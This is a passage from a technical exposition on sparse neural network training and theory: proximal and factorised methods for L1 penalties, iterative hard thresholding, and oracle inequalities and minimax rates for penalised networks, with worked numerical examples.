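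The gap disappears if the network consists of many separate branches that share only the inputs and whose outputs add up, and if the penalty uses the D-th power of each matrix's norm instead of its square. Wang and colleagues proved that under these conditions an equivalent convex problem exists at any depth. The equivalence requires at most one branch more than the number of samples times the number of outputs, which is 301 branches for the gene data. *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (2024) uses the same construction for three weight matrices, with a penalty on cubes. *A Library of Mirrors* (2024) rewrites deep parallel networks with low-dimensional data as ordinary lasso problems. A network with one hidden layer already meets both conditions, since each neuron is its own branch and the D-th power is the square.

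Ordinary weight decay on a branched network does not meet the second condition. If D = 3, rescaling within each branch turns the squared penalty into a sum of 2/3 powers, as in the diagonal network with three factors. This penalty promotes sparsity more strongly than the lasso, but it is not convex.

Parhi and Nowak showed that weight decay in a standard deep ReLU network still amounts to a penalty containing the product of the lengths of each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors, so it can remove neurons. But the incoming weights of one layer are the outgoing weights of the layer before, so the products share weights, and no rescaling turns them into separate penalties on a fixed list of features.

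## Getting exact zeros out of network training

With an L1 penalty, the weights that minimise the penalised error may include many exact zeros, but ordinary gradient descent usually produces none. Results about minimisers therefore may not hold for a trained network, whose weights are those the algorithm had reached when it stopped.

### Why gradient descent misses zero

For a single weight w with the objective ½(z − w)² + λ|w|, where z = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, soft thresholding gives a minimum at exactly zero. The slope is w + 0.1 when w is positive and w − 0.9 when w is negative, so it jumps from −0.9 to 0.1 at zero instead of shrinking gradually. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 therefore moves a weight just above zero down by about 0.01 and a weight just below zero up by about 0.09. The weight keeps crossing zero within a band from about −0.01 to 0.09. A step size 100 times smaller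 makes the band 100 times narrower, but the weight still lands on exactly zero only by coincidence.

Even if the weight reached exactly zero, it would not stay there. The absolute value has no defined slope at zero, so software has to use some value there. *ProxSTORM* (2025) used a slope of zero for the Adam optimiser. Then only the data act on the weight, and the next step moves it to 0.04.

In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) tested this on a lasso problem with orthogonal inputs, where the exact solution is known. Gradient descent on the L1 objective never reached a sparse solution, even with the best of four step sizes. An engineer can set small weights to zero after training, but the oscillation makes it hard to tell which weights should be zero. In the example above, a weight whose correct value is 0.05 would look the same as one whose correct value is zero.

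### The proximal step

Proximal gradient descent treats the error and the penalty separately. With step size η, each round has two steps:

1. Take a gradient step on the unpenalised error: v = w − η × (slope of the error at w).
2. Apply soft thresholding: w = sign(v) · max(|v| − ηλ, 0).

The second step finds the w that exactly minimises ½(w − v)² + ηλ|w|, which balances staying close to v against the penalty. The table compares both methods on the same weight, starting from 0.05, with η = 0.1 and a threshold ηλ of 0.05.

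| Round | Gradient descent | Proximal: after step 1 | Proximal: after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0350 | 0.0850 | 0.0350 |
| 2 | 0.0215 | 0.0715 | 0.0215 |
| 3 | 0.0094 | 0.0594 | 0.0094 |
| 4 | −0.0016 | 0.0484 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0886 | 0.0400 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.0697 | 0.0400 | 0 |

The two methods agree until the weight would cross zero. Gradient descent then overshoots zero, while soft thresholding sets the weight to zero and keeps it there, because fitting the data would only move it to 0.04, which is below the threshold. For a weight with z = 3, repeating the same two steps converges to 2.5, the lasso solution.

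For linear regression, this procedure is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. In a network, only the slope calculation changes. With a group lasso, the second step shrinks the length of each group's weight vector, so it can set all 50 of a gene's outgoing weights to zero at once. *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (2026) describes a proximal step of this kind as pruning inside the optimiser.

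Networks add a complication, because training usually estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples. Suppose that half the batches give z = 0.7 and half give z = 0.1, so the average is still 0.4. A batch with z = 0.7 moves a weight from zero to 0.07, and thresholding reduces this only to 0.02, so the weight leaves zero whenever such a batch comes up. A smaller step size doesn't prevent this, because it shrinks the movement and the threshold in the same proportion.

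*Local Convergence Properties of SAGA/Prox-SVRG and Acceleration* (2018) gives an example in which proximal training on random batches never settles on the correct set of zeros. *A Normal Map-Based Proximal Stochastic Gradient Method* (2023) describes it as well known that such training gives less sparse solutions than the same algorithm with exact gradients.

Averaging the slopes over many batches solves the problem. In the example, the average of z over 100 batches has a standard deviation of 0.03, so it rarely exceeds the threshold of 0.5. Huang and Lee (2024), in *Regularized Adaptive Momentum Dual Averaging with an Efficient Inexact Subproblem Solver*, built this idea into an optimiser that also adapts the step size to each weight. They proved that if training converges to a stationary point, where the slope conditions for a minimum hold, the weights match that point's pattern of zeros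 after a finite number of steps. The proof assumes, among other technical conditions, that the slope of the average error changes smoothly with the weights. In experiments on images, language and speech, the method produced sparser networks with better predictions than competing methods. However, the guarantee covers only the stationary point that training reaches, and another might have a lower penalised error or a better set of zeros.

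### Training the factors instead

Factorised training avoids the L1 penalty's kink at zero by writing each weight as a product of D factors, applying weight decay to the factors, and multiplying them together after training. With two factors, this is equivalent to an L1 penalty on the original weights, by the same identity that applies to diagonal networks.

Hoff (2016) developed the method for linear models in *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*. If w = uv and v is fixed, finding the best u is a ridge regression, which has an exact formula. The algorithm alternates between solving for u and solving for v. For z = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, starting from v = 1, the product uv is 0.050 after the first round, 0.015 after the second and 0.006 after the third. It falls below one millionth after 13 rounds but never reaches zero, so a cut-off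 is needed to set small values to zero. Hoff warned that the cut-off can trap the algorithm, because a factor that reaches exactly zero stays there.

Ziyin and Wang applied the two-factor version to networks and trained the factors with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The single-weight example shows why this works better than gradient descent on the L1 penalty. When both factors are small and equal, a step of size 0.1 shrinks each by about 1%, so they approach zero without jumping past it. Noise from random batches also has almost no effect on a weight near zero, whereas in the proximal method it keeps pushing the weight away from zero. A batch with z = 0.7 makes the factors grow by 2% and one with z = 0.1 shrinks them by 4%, so they still shrink on average.

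Ziyin and Wang proved that, for a differentiable error, the local minima of the factorised objective match those of the L1-penalised objective. Factorisation therefore neither adds bad minima nor removes existing ones. On the image classifier ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, the method kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 90% with only one weight in 500 remaining, compared with 93% for the full network. It increased training time by about 5%.

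They also tested the method on six sets of gene measurements, averaging 300 samples, 40,000 genes and 10 classes. They multiplied each gene by a trainable factor, or gate, and fed the results to a linear model and a network, which they trained together. This combination correctly classified 19% to 58% of new samples, compared with 7% to 18% for a network trained by gradient descent on an L1 penalty. But the gated linear model alone came within two percentage points of the combination on four data sets and beat it on a fifth. So most of the improvement did not need a network, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of better optimisation.

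Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, extended gates to arbitrary groups of weights and any number of factors. With one gate per group, the penalty is equivalent to a group lasso, but the two are exactly equal only when the gate and its group of weights have equal length. The researchers calculated that, in the limit of small steps, the difference between the two squared lengths shrinks exponentially during training. With λ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, it halves about every 350 steps.

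### More than two factors

In *Deep Weight Factorization*, Kolb and colleagues split every weight of a network into D factors. They proved that the resulting objective has the same local and global minima as one with the penalty λ Σ |w|^(2/D).

Training these networks requires a different initialisation. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, a standard method draws weights with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If each of three factors starts at this scale, their product has a standard deviation of about 0.00003, and almost no signal passes through the layer. Larger factors can restore the right standard deviation, but most products then lie very close to zero and a few are very large. The smallest products barely change during training, because the error's gradient for each factor is proportional to the product of the others. Kolb and colleagues therefore also excluded very small and very large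 starting factors. Standard initialisation had worked well for Ziyin and Wang with two factors, but in Kolb and colleagues' experiments it rarely worked with two and consistently failed with more.

Sparsity also depends on the step size. A small fully connected network with four factors per weight became 99.4% sparse when trained with large steps. With small steps it predicted equally well but did not become sparse. In a four-factor ResNet-18, large steps throughout training produced sparsity but poor predictions, while starting with large steps and reducing them later produced sparsity and good predictions. The equivalence theorem cannot explain this, because the minima are the same for every step size. Kolb and colleagues conjecture that the noise from large steps drives factors towards zero, where they stay.

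The comparison with ordinary L1 training used LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With two factors, the network reached 80% accuracy with about one in 350 weights remaining. The smallest weights were then removed from every trained network, so that the L1-trained one also had exact zeros. This did not make up for the difference in training, because the L1-trained network still needed twice as many weights as the two-factor network, and three times as many as the three-factor one, to reach 80% accuracy.

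The next table compares factorisation with two pruning methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights after training, while SynFlow chooses which weights to remove before training starts. Each entry is the compression ratio (total weights divided by remaining weights) of the sparsest network whose accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the full network's.

| Method | LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet |
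|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 141 | 466 | 484 | 60 |
| Three factors | 506 | 573 | 440 | 67 |
| Four factors | 486 | 445 | 215 | 13 |
| Magnitude pruning | 156 | 211 | 37 | 60 |
| SynFlow | 141 | 210 | 46 | 24 |

With three factors per weight, LeNet-300-100 keeps about 530 of its 267,000 parameters. The advantage over magnitude pruning nearly disappears on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest of these tasks, where three factors do only slightly better and four do much worse. Kolb and colleagues found no gain in sparsity beyond four factors. Their benchmark did not include proximal training, so it doesn't show which way of handling the L1 penalty works best.

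### Iterative hard thresholding

Iterative hard thresholding limits the number of non-zero weights directly. Each round takes a gradient step, keeps a fixed number of the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. If the gradient step gives (2.8, −0.6, 0.3) and the limit is one weight, the result is (2.8, 0, 0). Soft thresholding at 0.5 would give (2.3, −0.1, 0). Hard thresholding avoids shrinkage bias because it leaves the weights it keeps unchanged.

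Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci used this algorithm to give what they describe as the first guarantee of recovering the weights of a sparse ReLU network. The responses are generated without noise by a planted network, whose weights the algorithm must find. This network has one hidden layer, one output and no biases, and its inputs are independent Gaussian variables.

The method builds on the convex reformulation, which replaces trainable neurons with a fixed list of activation patterns. A matrix A has one column for each combination of pattern and input variable, containing the variable's values for the samples on which the pattern makes a neuron active and zeros for the others. The network's responses are then y = Aw, where each entry of w is an incoming weight times the neuron's output weight. Finding the network's weights becomes a linear regression with a very large number of columns. The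 theorem assumes that the list contains every pattern a sparse neuron could produce.

There are two main assumptions:

- **Planted weights.** Each neuron uses only a few inputs. Either its non-zero incoming weights are all 1 or −1 and its output weight is arbitrary, or its incoming weights are arbitrary and its output weight is 1 or −1.
- **Activation patterns.** Every pattern switches on for at least a fraction ε of the samples, and any two patterns differ on at least a fraction γ of them.

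The recovery proof uses only the assumption about patterns. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci argue that, given enough samples, this assumption follows with high probability from the assumption about weights.

The central step is a lemma about restricted strong convexity. It states that, for a large enough sample, there is a positive α such that

‖Aδ‖² ≥ α‖δ‖²

for every change δ that involves only a limited number of weights, once the columns of A have length 1. Any such change must then alter the responses, much as the restricted eigenvalue condition requires for the lasso. The lemma also gives an upper limit, β‖δ‖². An existing theorem about hard thresholding then implies that the algorithm converges to the planted weights. The algorithm must keep at least 32(β/α)² times as many weights as the planted network has, so if the true number is 10, it keeps at least 320.

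However, the lemma does not hold for the full list of patterns. The planted network ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), which equals x₁, is a counterexample. In the matrix A, it is the sum of two columns, one equal to x₁ on the samples where x₁ is positive and the other equal to x₁ on those where it is negative. Splitting the samples by the sign of x₂ instead gives two other columns that also sum to x₁. Each of these four patterns is active on about half the samples, and any two differ on at least about half, so both assumptions hold. But two different sparse vectors w give identical responses, so no algorithm could tell which one is planted.

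The proof wrongly bounds the smallest eigenvalue using only the largest correlation between two columns, which is valid for two columns but not for the four in the example. The convex reformulation also requires each neuron's weights to produce its own pattern. This algorithm drops that constraint, and a corrected theorem might restore it. The constraint rules out the second solution here, because a neuron that reads only x₁ cannot switch on according to the sign of x₂.

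Experiments provide separate evidence that hard thresholding works. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci generated 50,000 samples with 100 inputs from planted networks. Hard thresholding almost always fitted these data better than iterative magnitude pruning, which repeatedly trains a network, removes the smallest weights and retrains the rest. When the task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones using a single neuron connected to a single pixel, hard thresholding reached 98.9% accuracy in 1.2 seconds, while iterative pruning did no better than chance. On all ten digits, hard thresholding reached 88.7%, against 77.7% for pruning, but took three times as long.

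These experiments started from a random sample of patterns instead of a full list and updated them as the weights changed, a procedure the theorem does not cover. In one test with 10 neurons and 500 non-zero weights, updating them at least every four steps reproduced the planted network to numerical precision within 100 steps. Without updates, the fit remained poor.

Even a corrected theorem would apply to hard thresholding rather than the lasso, because the algorithm has no L1 penalty. Its convergence would not show that the minimiser of an L1-penalised error has the same non-zero weights as the planted network.

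### Local minima that remain

In a linear model with two factors per weight, every local minimum is global. With three factors, some local minima may not be global, even for a single weight. With z = 2 and λ = 0.5, for example, the objective is ½(2 − w)² + ½|w|^(2/3). Its global minimum is 0.76, at w = 1.72. It also has a local minimum of 2 at w = 0, because the penalty rises infinitely steeply there. If the three factors start equal and their product is between 0 and about 0.0046, gradient descent with small steps shrinks the weight to zero, even though the data strongly support a large value. Under the standard initialisation for 1,000 inputs, nearly all three-factor weights would start below that size.

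A zero produced by training can therefore reflect a small starting value rather than an irrelevant input. This does not happen when each weight is written as a product of two factors, because a small weight then grows whenever the gradient of the error with respect to it exceeds λ in magnitude. But the error of a ReLU network is non-convex, so it can still have several local minima after an L1 penalty is added.

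Algorithms that reach different minima can still estimate the coefficients about equally well. Hoff compared three algorithms for logistic regression on 100 simulated data sets, using the penalty that corresponds to four factors per coefficient. One algorithm worked on the factors and the other two on the coefficients. Their final objective values differed by 1% or more on 18 data sets, and by up to 4.3%, but the average errors in the estimated coefficients were nearly identical. These models had only 100 coefficients and no hidden layers, so the result may not extend to networks.

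The slope conditions that confirm a global minimum for a linear lasso show only that a network has reached a stationary point. The slow-rate argument requires only that the fitted model's penalised error is no higher than the true model's. In a simulation with a planted network, a researcher can compare these two errors directly. With real data, the true network is unknown, so low training error and many exact zeros are not enough to show that this requirement is met.

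## Prediction error of L1-penalised networks

The slow-rate proof depends on the input variables only through the effective noise, so it works for any list of features, even an infinite list containing the output of every possible neuron. Statisticians have used this to bound the prediction error of L1-penalised networks. Their bounds fall like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and with enough inputs no method can improve on this rate over all networks with limited L1 norms. Theorems that give faster rates for sparse networks replace the ordinary L1 penalty with a limit on the number of non-zero weights or with a different penalty.

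### A lasso over every possible neuron

Massart and Meynet (2010), in *An ℓ₁-Oracle Inequality for the Lasso*, applied the lasso to threshold neurons, which output 1 when w·x + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Each choice of w and b gives one feature, and a network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of these features. The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. The incoming weights need no penalty, because multiplying w and b by a positive number doesn't change the neuron's output.

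The list of features is infinite, but only their values for the n patients matter. A flat boundary can divide n points in p dimensions in at most (n+1)^(p+1) ways, so at most that many neurons differ on the sample. Putting this number in place of p in the lasso's usual λ gives a value proportional to σ√((p+1)·log(n+1)/n). For λ at least a fixed multiple of this size, Massart and Meynet proved that the expected error of the lasso is at most

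C · min over h of (error of h + λ‖h‖₁) + Cλσ/√n

where C is a constant, h is any network of this kind and ‖h‖₁ is the smallest sum of absolute output weights that produces it. "Error" means the average squared difference from the true function over the patients in the sample. The true function can be anything, but the bound is small only if a network with modest output weights comes close to it.

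The bound contains the number of inputs itself, whereas the linear lasso's bound contains only its logarithm. With 1,000 genes and 300 patients, this dependence reflects a real weakness of threshold neurons. If no patient's measurements are redundant, some neuron switches on for exactly those patients whose noise is positive. The average product of its output and the noise stays at about 0.4σ until there are more patients than genes. Massart and Meynet present their result as purely theoretical, because no algorithm can compute a lasso over this infinite list.

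### Penalising only the last layer

A ReLU neuron's output grows in proportion to its incoming weights, so a limit on those weights also limits how closely the neuron can match the noise. Taheri, Xie and Lederer (2020), in *Statistical Guarantees for Regularized Neural Networks*, and later Lederer built estimators on this idea. Lederer's version writes the network as f(x) = a·g(x), where g(x) holds the outputs of the last hidden layer. It minimises

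(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − a·g(xᵢ))² + λ‖a‖₁

over the output weights a and all the inner weights. The only constraint is that the absolute weights in each inner layer sum to at most 1. The network has no biases, though one can treat a bias as a weight on a constant input.

The constraint excludes no function that a ReLU network of the same size can compute, because the weights of each inner layer can be divided by the sum of their absolute values and the output weights multiplied by the product of those sums without changing the function. In the earlier two-neuron network, without its biases, the absolute incoming weights sum to 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 7. Dividing them by 7 and multiplying the output weights by 7 changes the output weights from 3 and −2 to 21 and −14, so ‖a‖₁ rises from 5 to 35. The penalty on the last layer therefore measures the magnitude of the weights in the whole network.

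Taheri and colleagues had used a slightly different form, κ·g(x), where the absolute values of all the weights in g sum to at most 1 and the penalty is λκ. They introduced it because an ordinary penalty on all the weights is hard to analyse. Let M be the product of the layers' absolute sums. Rescaling can reduce an ordinary L1 penalty to (L+1)·M^(1/(L+1)) for L hidden layers, which is 2√M for one hidden layer. The network's match with the noise can grow in proportion to M, so no fixed λ keeps the penalty above it for every M. Lederer considers the difference between the penalties small because it mainly concerns how the weights are scaled. Each penalty does select a network with the lowest training error for its value of M, but they select different values of M, and the proof below works only for the penalty on the last layer.

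### The proof

Let f̂ be the fitted network, f = a·g any other network that satisfies the constraint, and f* the true function. Each symbol also stands for the vector of the function's values for the n patients. The penalised error of f̂ is no higher than that of f, and the same algebra as in the linear proof gives

(1/2n)‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ (1/2n)‖f − f*‖² + (1/n) ε·(f̂ − f) + λ‖a‖₁ − λ‖â‖₁

The effective noise, which in the linear proof involved only the inputs, becomes

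λ₀ = max |(1/n) Σᵢ εᵢh(xᵢ)|

where h is the output of a neuron in the last hidden layer and the maximum runs over every permitted choice of inner weights. It covers all the features that the network could have learned, not only those it did learn. Since f̂ and f are weighted sums of such features, the noise term is at most λ₀(‖â‖₁ + ‖a‖₁). If λ is at least λ₀, the terms in â cancel or help, leaving

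(1/n)‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ (1/n)‖f − f*‖² + 4λ‖a‖₁

This is an oracle inequality because it holds for every f, including the one with the smallest right-hand side. If the true function is a network in the class, the first term on the right is zero and the error is at most 4λ‖a*‖₁, which has the same form as the linear lasso's bound of 4λ‖β*‖₁. The proof does not use convexity or the uniqueness of the weights, so the bound holds despite the symmetries of ReLU networks.

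### Width, depth and the size of the bound

The rate depends on how large λ₀ is. Lederer proved that, for a network with P weights and one output, λ₀ is with probability at least 1 − 1/n no more than a constant times

v∞ · √(L·log(2nP)³/n)

The constant depends on the noise, and v∞ is the root mean square, across patients, of each patient's largest absolute measurement. This result assumes "connection sparsity", where the network has few non-zero weights. For "node sparsity", where few neurons are active, Lederer used a group lasso that groups the weights leaving each neuron or input. The bound on λ₀ then has an extra factor of √(width), and the length of each patient's measurement vector replaces the largest measurement. The table gives the remaining factors for networks with one hidden layer, 1,000 genes and 300 patients.

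| Hidden neurons | Weights | Connection sparsity: √(log(2nP)³/n) | Node sparsity: the same × √width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,050 | 4.1 | 29 |
| 5,000 | 5,005,000 | 5.9 | 416 |

Making the network 100 times wider raises the first factor by 43% but multiplies the second by 14. But the two columns describe different sets of networks, because the group norms permit denser layers. Both bounds are large. Reducing the connection-sparsity factor for 50 neurons to 0.1 would require data from about 1.7 million patients.

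For one hidden layer, a more direct argument gives a bound that does not depend on the width. The definition of λ₀ involves one neuron at a time, and by a standard contraction inequality, applying the ReLU at most doubles the average effective noise of a linear model. With Gaussian noise, the average effective noise on the gene data is at most 0.23σ for the linear lasso, and therefore at most 0.45σ for a ReLU network of any width.

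The limit on the inner weights can also apply to each neuron separately, which leaves λ₀ unchanged and can make ‖a‖₁ much smaller. Suppose ten neurons each take one gene as input, with incoming and output weights of 1. If the incoming weights of the whole layer must sum to 1, each neuron has an incoming weight of 0.1 and needs an output weight of 10, so ‖a‖₁ is 100. If the limit applies per neuron, ‖a‖₁ is 10, which is the path norm.

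These numbers show roughly how much looser the error bound is for a network than for the linear lasso when the true relationship is linear. A ReLU network needs two neurons to reproduce x₁, as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), so a linear function of ten genes with coefficients of 1 has ‖a‖₁ = 20 in the network instead of ‖β‖₁ = 10. The effective noise also doubles, so the network's bound is four times the linear lasso's, and reducing it to the same level takes 16 times as many patients.

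The theorem of Taheri and colleagues does not show that deeper networks need less data. Its bound contains the factor (2/L)^L·√L, which falls rapidly as layers are added "if everything else [is] fixed", but κ also depends on depth when the layer norms stay the same. If the weights of all L + 1 layers share a budget of 1 equally, each layer gets 1/(L+1), and κ must be (L+1)^(L+1) times the product of the original norms. Multiplying (L+1)^(L+1) by the first factor gives 8 for one hidden layer and about 92,000 for ten.

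With a separate limit on each layer's weights, Lederer's bound grows only like √L for a given ‖a‖₁. Lederer argues that ‖a‖₁ need not grow with depth either, because the true function stays the same. This is only partly convincing when the limit applies to whole layers, because passing two values through an extra layer unchanged takes weights that sum to 2, so each such layer doubles ‖a‖₁.

Lederer's other improvement is to replace the length of the input vector in the earlier bound with its largest entry. For 1,000 standardised gene measurements, the length is about 32, while the largest entry is about 3.5 if the genes are independent and Gaussian. Lederer found that the length was about 9 times the largest entry for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 12 times for Fashion-MNIST.

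All these bounds concern patients in the sample. For new patients, Taheri and colleagues bound the expected squared error by 1.01 times that of the true network, plus terms that shrink with n. The true network itself has an error of σ², so the bound stays at least 0.01σ² above that error however large n is. Lederer allows any factor above 1, but the constant in the shrinking term depends on the factor chosen.

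### Why no method beats the slow rate

The lower bound of Golestaneh and colleagues, V√(log(p)/n), shows that the slow rate is not just a product of a crude proof. In their class, the absolute weights into each neuron of the first layer sum to at most 1, those of all later layers together sum to at most v, and V = (v/L)^L. The proof constructs a large set of networks that differ from one another but that the data can hardly tell apart:

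1. Choose k of the p inputs and let f(x) be V/k times the sum of ReLU(xⱼ) over the chosen inputs. The class contains this function, since one layer can apply the ReLU to each input, the next can add up the chosen ones and the rest can rescale the result.
2. Keep only choices that differ in enough inputs. The logarithm of the number that remain is at least proportional to k·log(p), and the squared distance between any two of the functions is proportional to V²/k.
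3. Pick one of these functions at random as the truth. With Gaussian noise, n samples carry an amount of information about its identity that is at most proportional to nV²/(kσ²).
4. Apply Fano's inequality. If this information is less than about half the logarithm of the number of candidates, every method picks the wrong function about half the time or more. Its average squared error is then at least proportional to V²/k.

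The bound is strongest when k is as small as step 4 permits, which is about (V/σ)·√(n/log(p)). Substituting this into V²/k gives Vσ√(log(p)/n). As the data grow, the hardest functions therefore depend on more genes, each with a smaller effect. With V = σ = 1 and constants ignored, they depend on about 7 of the 1,000 genes when there are 300 patients and 66 when there are 30,000.

The construction requires k to be at most p/10, so the number of inputs must grow roughly like √n. For 1,000 genes, again ignoring constants, the lower bound stops applying at about 69,000 patients, so it doesn't rule out a faster rate when p is fixed and n keeps growing.

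Golestaneh and colleagues also trained networks on increasing amounts of data from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of California house prices. They fitted two curves to the test error, c + α/√n and c + β/n, and the first fitted better for every data set and architecture, including convolutional networks. This is evidence against 1/n, but only weak evidence for 1/√n, because they compared just two exponents and one in between might fit better still. The experiments also don't test the theorem directly. The house-price data have only 8 inputs, so the proof's condition that k be at most p/10 cannot hold even for k = 1.

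### The contrast with linear regression

Golestaneh and colleagues conclude that networks need more data than classical methods, citing the 1/n rate of least squares in linear regression. That comparison changes the assumptions as well as the model. Least squares has an error of σ²p/n when p is fixed and smaller than n. Raskutti and colleagues proved that, over an L1 ball with many inputs, the best possible error for linear regression is proportional to √(log(p)/n), as it is for the networks.

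The candidate functions in the lower-bound proof are linear combinations of p fixed features, ReLU(x₁) to ReLU(xₚ). A statistician who knew this and ran a linear lasso on those features would face the same lower bound. The difficulty comes from having to find many small coefficients among a larger number of candidates, and it would remain even if the network had no features to learn.

Raskutti and colleagues also showed how the rate for linear models depends on sparsity. If the sum of |βⱼ|^q is bounded for some q between 0 and 1, the best possible error is proportional to (log(p)/n)^(1−q/2). This is the slow rate when q = 1 and approaches log(p)/n as q approaches 0. Linear models and networks differ more in what an efficient method can achieve under exact sparsity than in the best possible error. The lasso attains the fast rate in a linear model when the restricted eigenvalue condition holds,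 whereas the known fast rates for general ReLU networks are for other estimators.

### Fast rates for sparse networks

A slow-rate analysis typically controls the largest gap between training error and true error over a class of networks, and this gap is of order 1/√n. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, explain that fast-rate proofs keep an extra negative term, which grows in size as a network gets worse. This helps because the difference in error between a good network and the true function varies little from sample to sample, so a slightly worse network can look best by chance, but a much worse one rarely does.

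For networks with L layers and at most s non-zero weights, *Deep learning with missing data* (2025) gives an oracle inequality whose complexity term is proportional to sL/n, up to logarithms. Unlike earlier results, it requires no limit on the size of the weights or inputs. Rescaling the weights does not affect the complexity term, because it leaves the number of non-zero weights unchanged. The drawback, as with the search over all linear models with s inputs, is computation. The gene network has 50,050 weights, and there are about 4 × 10⁷⁵ ways to choose which 20 are non-zero.

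The number of non-zero weights must also suit the unknown function. In *Nonconvex Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks and its Optimality*, Ohn and Kim (2020) describe a 2020 theorem by Johannes Schmidt-Hieber for functions of p inputs with smoothness α (for whole-number α, roughly having α bounded derivatives). A ReLU network with about n^(p/(2α+p)) non-zero weights achieves an error of n^(−2α/(2α+p)), up to logarithms. No method has a better exponent. For two inputs and α = 2, the network needs about n^(1/3) non-zero weights and its error falls like n^(−2/3), so the error is again roughly the number of non-zero weights divided by n.

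With 1,000 inputs and α = 2, the exponent is 0.004, and halving the error would take 2²⁵¹ times as much data. The theorem assumes that the function is smooth, but not that it depends on only a few genes. Schmidt-Hieber obtained much better rates for functions built from simpler ones. If the response is a sum of smooth functions of one gene each, the exponent for α = 2 rises to 4/5, although the constants still depend on the number of genes.

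Ohn and Kim removed the need to know α by replacing the limit with a clipped L1 penalty:

λ Σⱼ min(|θⱼ|/τ, 1)

where θⱼ runs over all weights and biases. Below τ, the cost of a weight rises in proportion to its size, as in the lasso. Above τ, every weight costs the same, so the penalty does not shrink large weights. Ohn and Kim proved an oracle inequality for the global minimiser with λ proportional to log(n)⁵/n, and the resulting rate matches Schmidt-Hieber's up to logarithms for every α at once. Unlike the effective noise, this λ does not depend on the noise level.

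However, the values of λ and τ that the theorem requires make the penalty very different from a practical lasso. The threshold τ can be at most e^(−A·log(n)²) for a sufficiently large A. Even with A = 1 and 300 patients, that is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the penalty in effect counts non-zero weights. If the constant in λ is 1, each non-zero weight adds 20 to the penalty with 300 patients and still adds 0.5 with a million. Ohn and Kim also provide a training algorithm, which combines proximal steps with a series of L1-penalised approximations. It guarantees that the objective never increases, but it may not reach the global minimiser, and the theorem applies only to that minimiser.

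Weight decay can also lead to fast rates. In a network of parallel branches with L weight matrices each, it acts as a penalty on the 2/L powers of the branches' scales. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* uses this to study whether such networks can adapt to functions that are smooth in some places and change abruptly in others. One example is the class of single-input functions with bounded ∫|f‴(x)| dx. The best possible error for this class falls like n^(−0.857). Methods whose predictions are linear in the responses, such as smoothing splines, can do no better than n^(−0.833).

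For a network with L layers, the theorem gives an exponent of 6(1 − 2/L)/(7 − 2/L), plus an error term that shrinks exponentially with depth but not with n. The exponent is 0.71 for 10 layers and 0.84 for 100. It exceeds the linear methods' exponent only above 62 layers, so the theorem establishes an advantage only for very deep networks. The theorem's strength is that, with enough branches, the engineer has to tune only the weight decay and doesn't need to know how smooth the function is.

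*Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers under the Hard Margin* (2025) proves even faster rates for classification, assuming that the probability of a positive label is never close to one half. Its proof controls the tail probability of a single random variable, rather than using the usual bound on the worst gap over all networks. But the assumption fails if some patients are about equally likely to respond or not, and such near-ties are common in medical data.

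### Applying the theorems to a trained network

The oracle inequality for the last-layer penalty extends to imperfect training. If the penalised error of the fitted network exceeds that of the comparison network by δ, the same algebra adds 2δ to the bound. But nobody can measure δ on real data. Jiao and colleagues note that standard analyses assume zero optimisation error, whether they limit the number of weights or their size. Their paper also describes proofs that cover approximation, sampling and training together. These proofs compare the trained network with one constructed by hand, but they apply to parallel branches trained by projected gradient descent, which moves the weights back within fixed limits after each step.

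Choosing λ is another obstacle, because λ₀ depends on noise that the analyst never observes. Lederer calls cross-validation the natural choice but points out that no theorem guarantees it will give a suitable λ. If the noise level were known, an analyst could estimate λ₀ for a linear model by simulating noise and computing its match with each input. For a network, the analyst would have to find the inner weights that best match the simulated noise, which is itself a non-convex problem.

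A small prediction error also leaves much uncertainty about the weights. In the linear example with ten relevant genes, coefficients of 1 and σ = 1, the bound for 300 patients and λ = 0.45 is 4 × 0.45 × 20 = 36. A network that ignored every gene and predicted the average response would have an error of only about 10. With 30,000 patients the bound falls to 3.6, but if the genes are uncorrelated, a network could miss three of the ten relevant genes and still satisfy the bound.

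## When a penalised network provably finds the relevant inputs

Proving that a network finds the relevant inputs requires separate theorems, which define relevance through the network's function because different weights can produce the same function. In *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, Dinh and Ho (2020) treat an input as irrelevant if changing it never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. A method is selection consistent if, with probability tending to one as the sample grows, it sets every weight from an irrelevant input to zero and keeps at least one non-zero weight from each relevant input.

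This definition makes sense only if the inputs can vary separately. If two genes always have identical measurements, no amount of data can show which one matters. Dinh and Ho therefore assume that every combination of input values within some bounded region can occur. This rules out exact duplicates but allows strong correlations.

### Why the linear proof breaks

Under the restricted eigenvalue condition, a small prediction error in the linear lasso implies a small coefficient error, because the prediction error grows at least in proportion to the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. A network may not have a single true weight vector from which to measure that distance, and its prediction error may grow more slowly.

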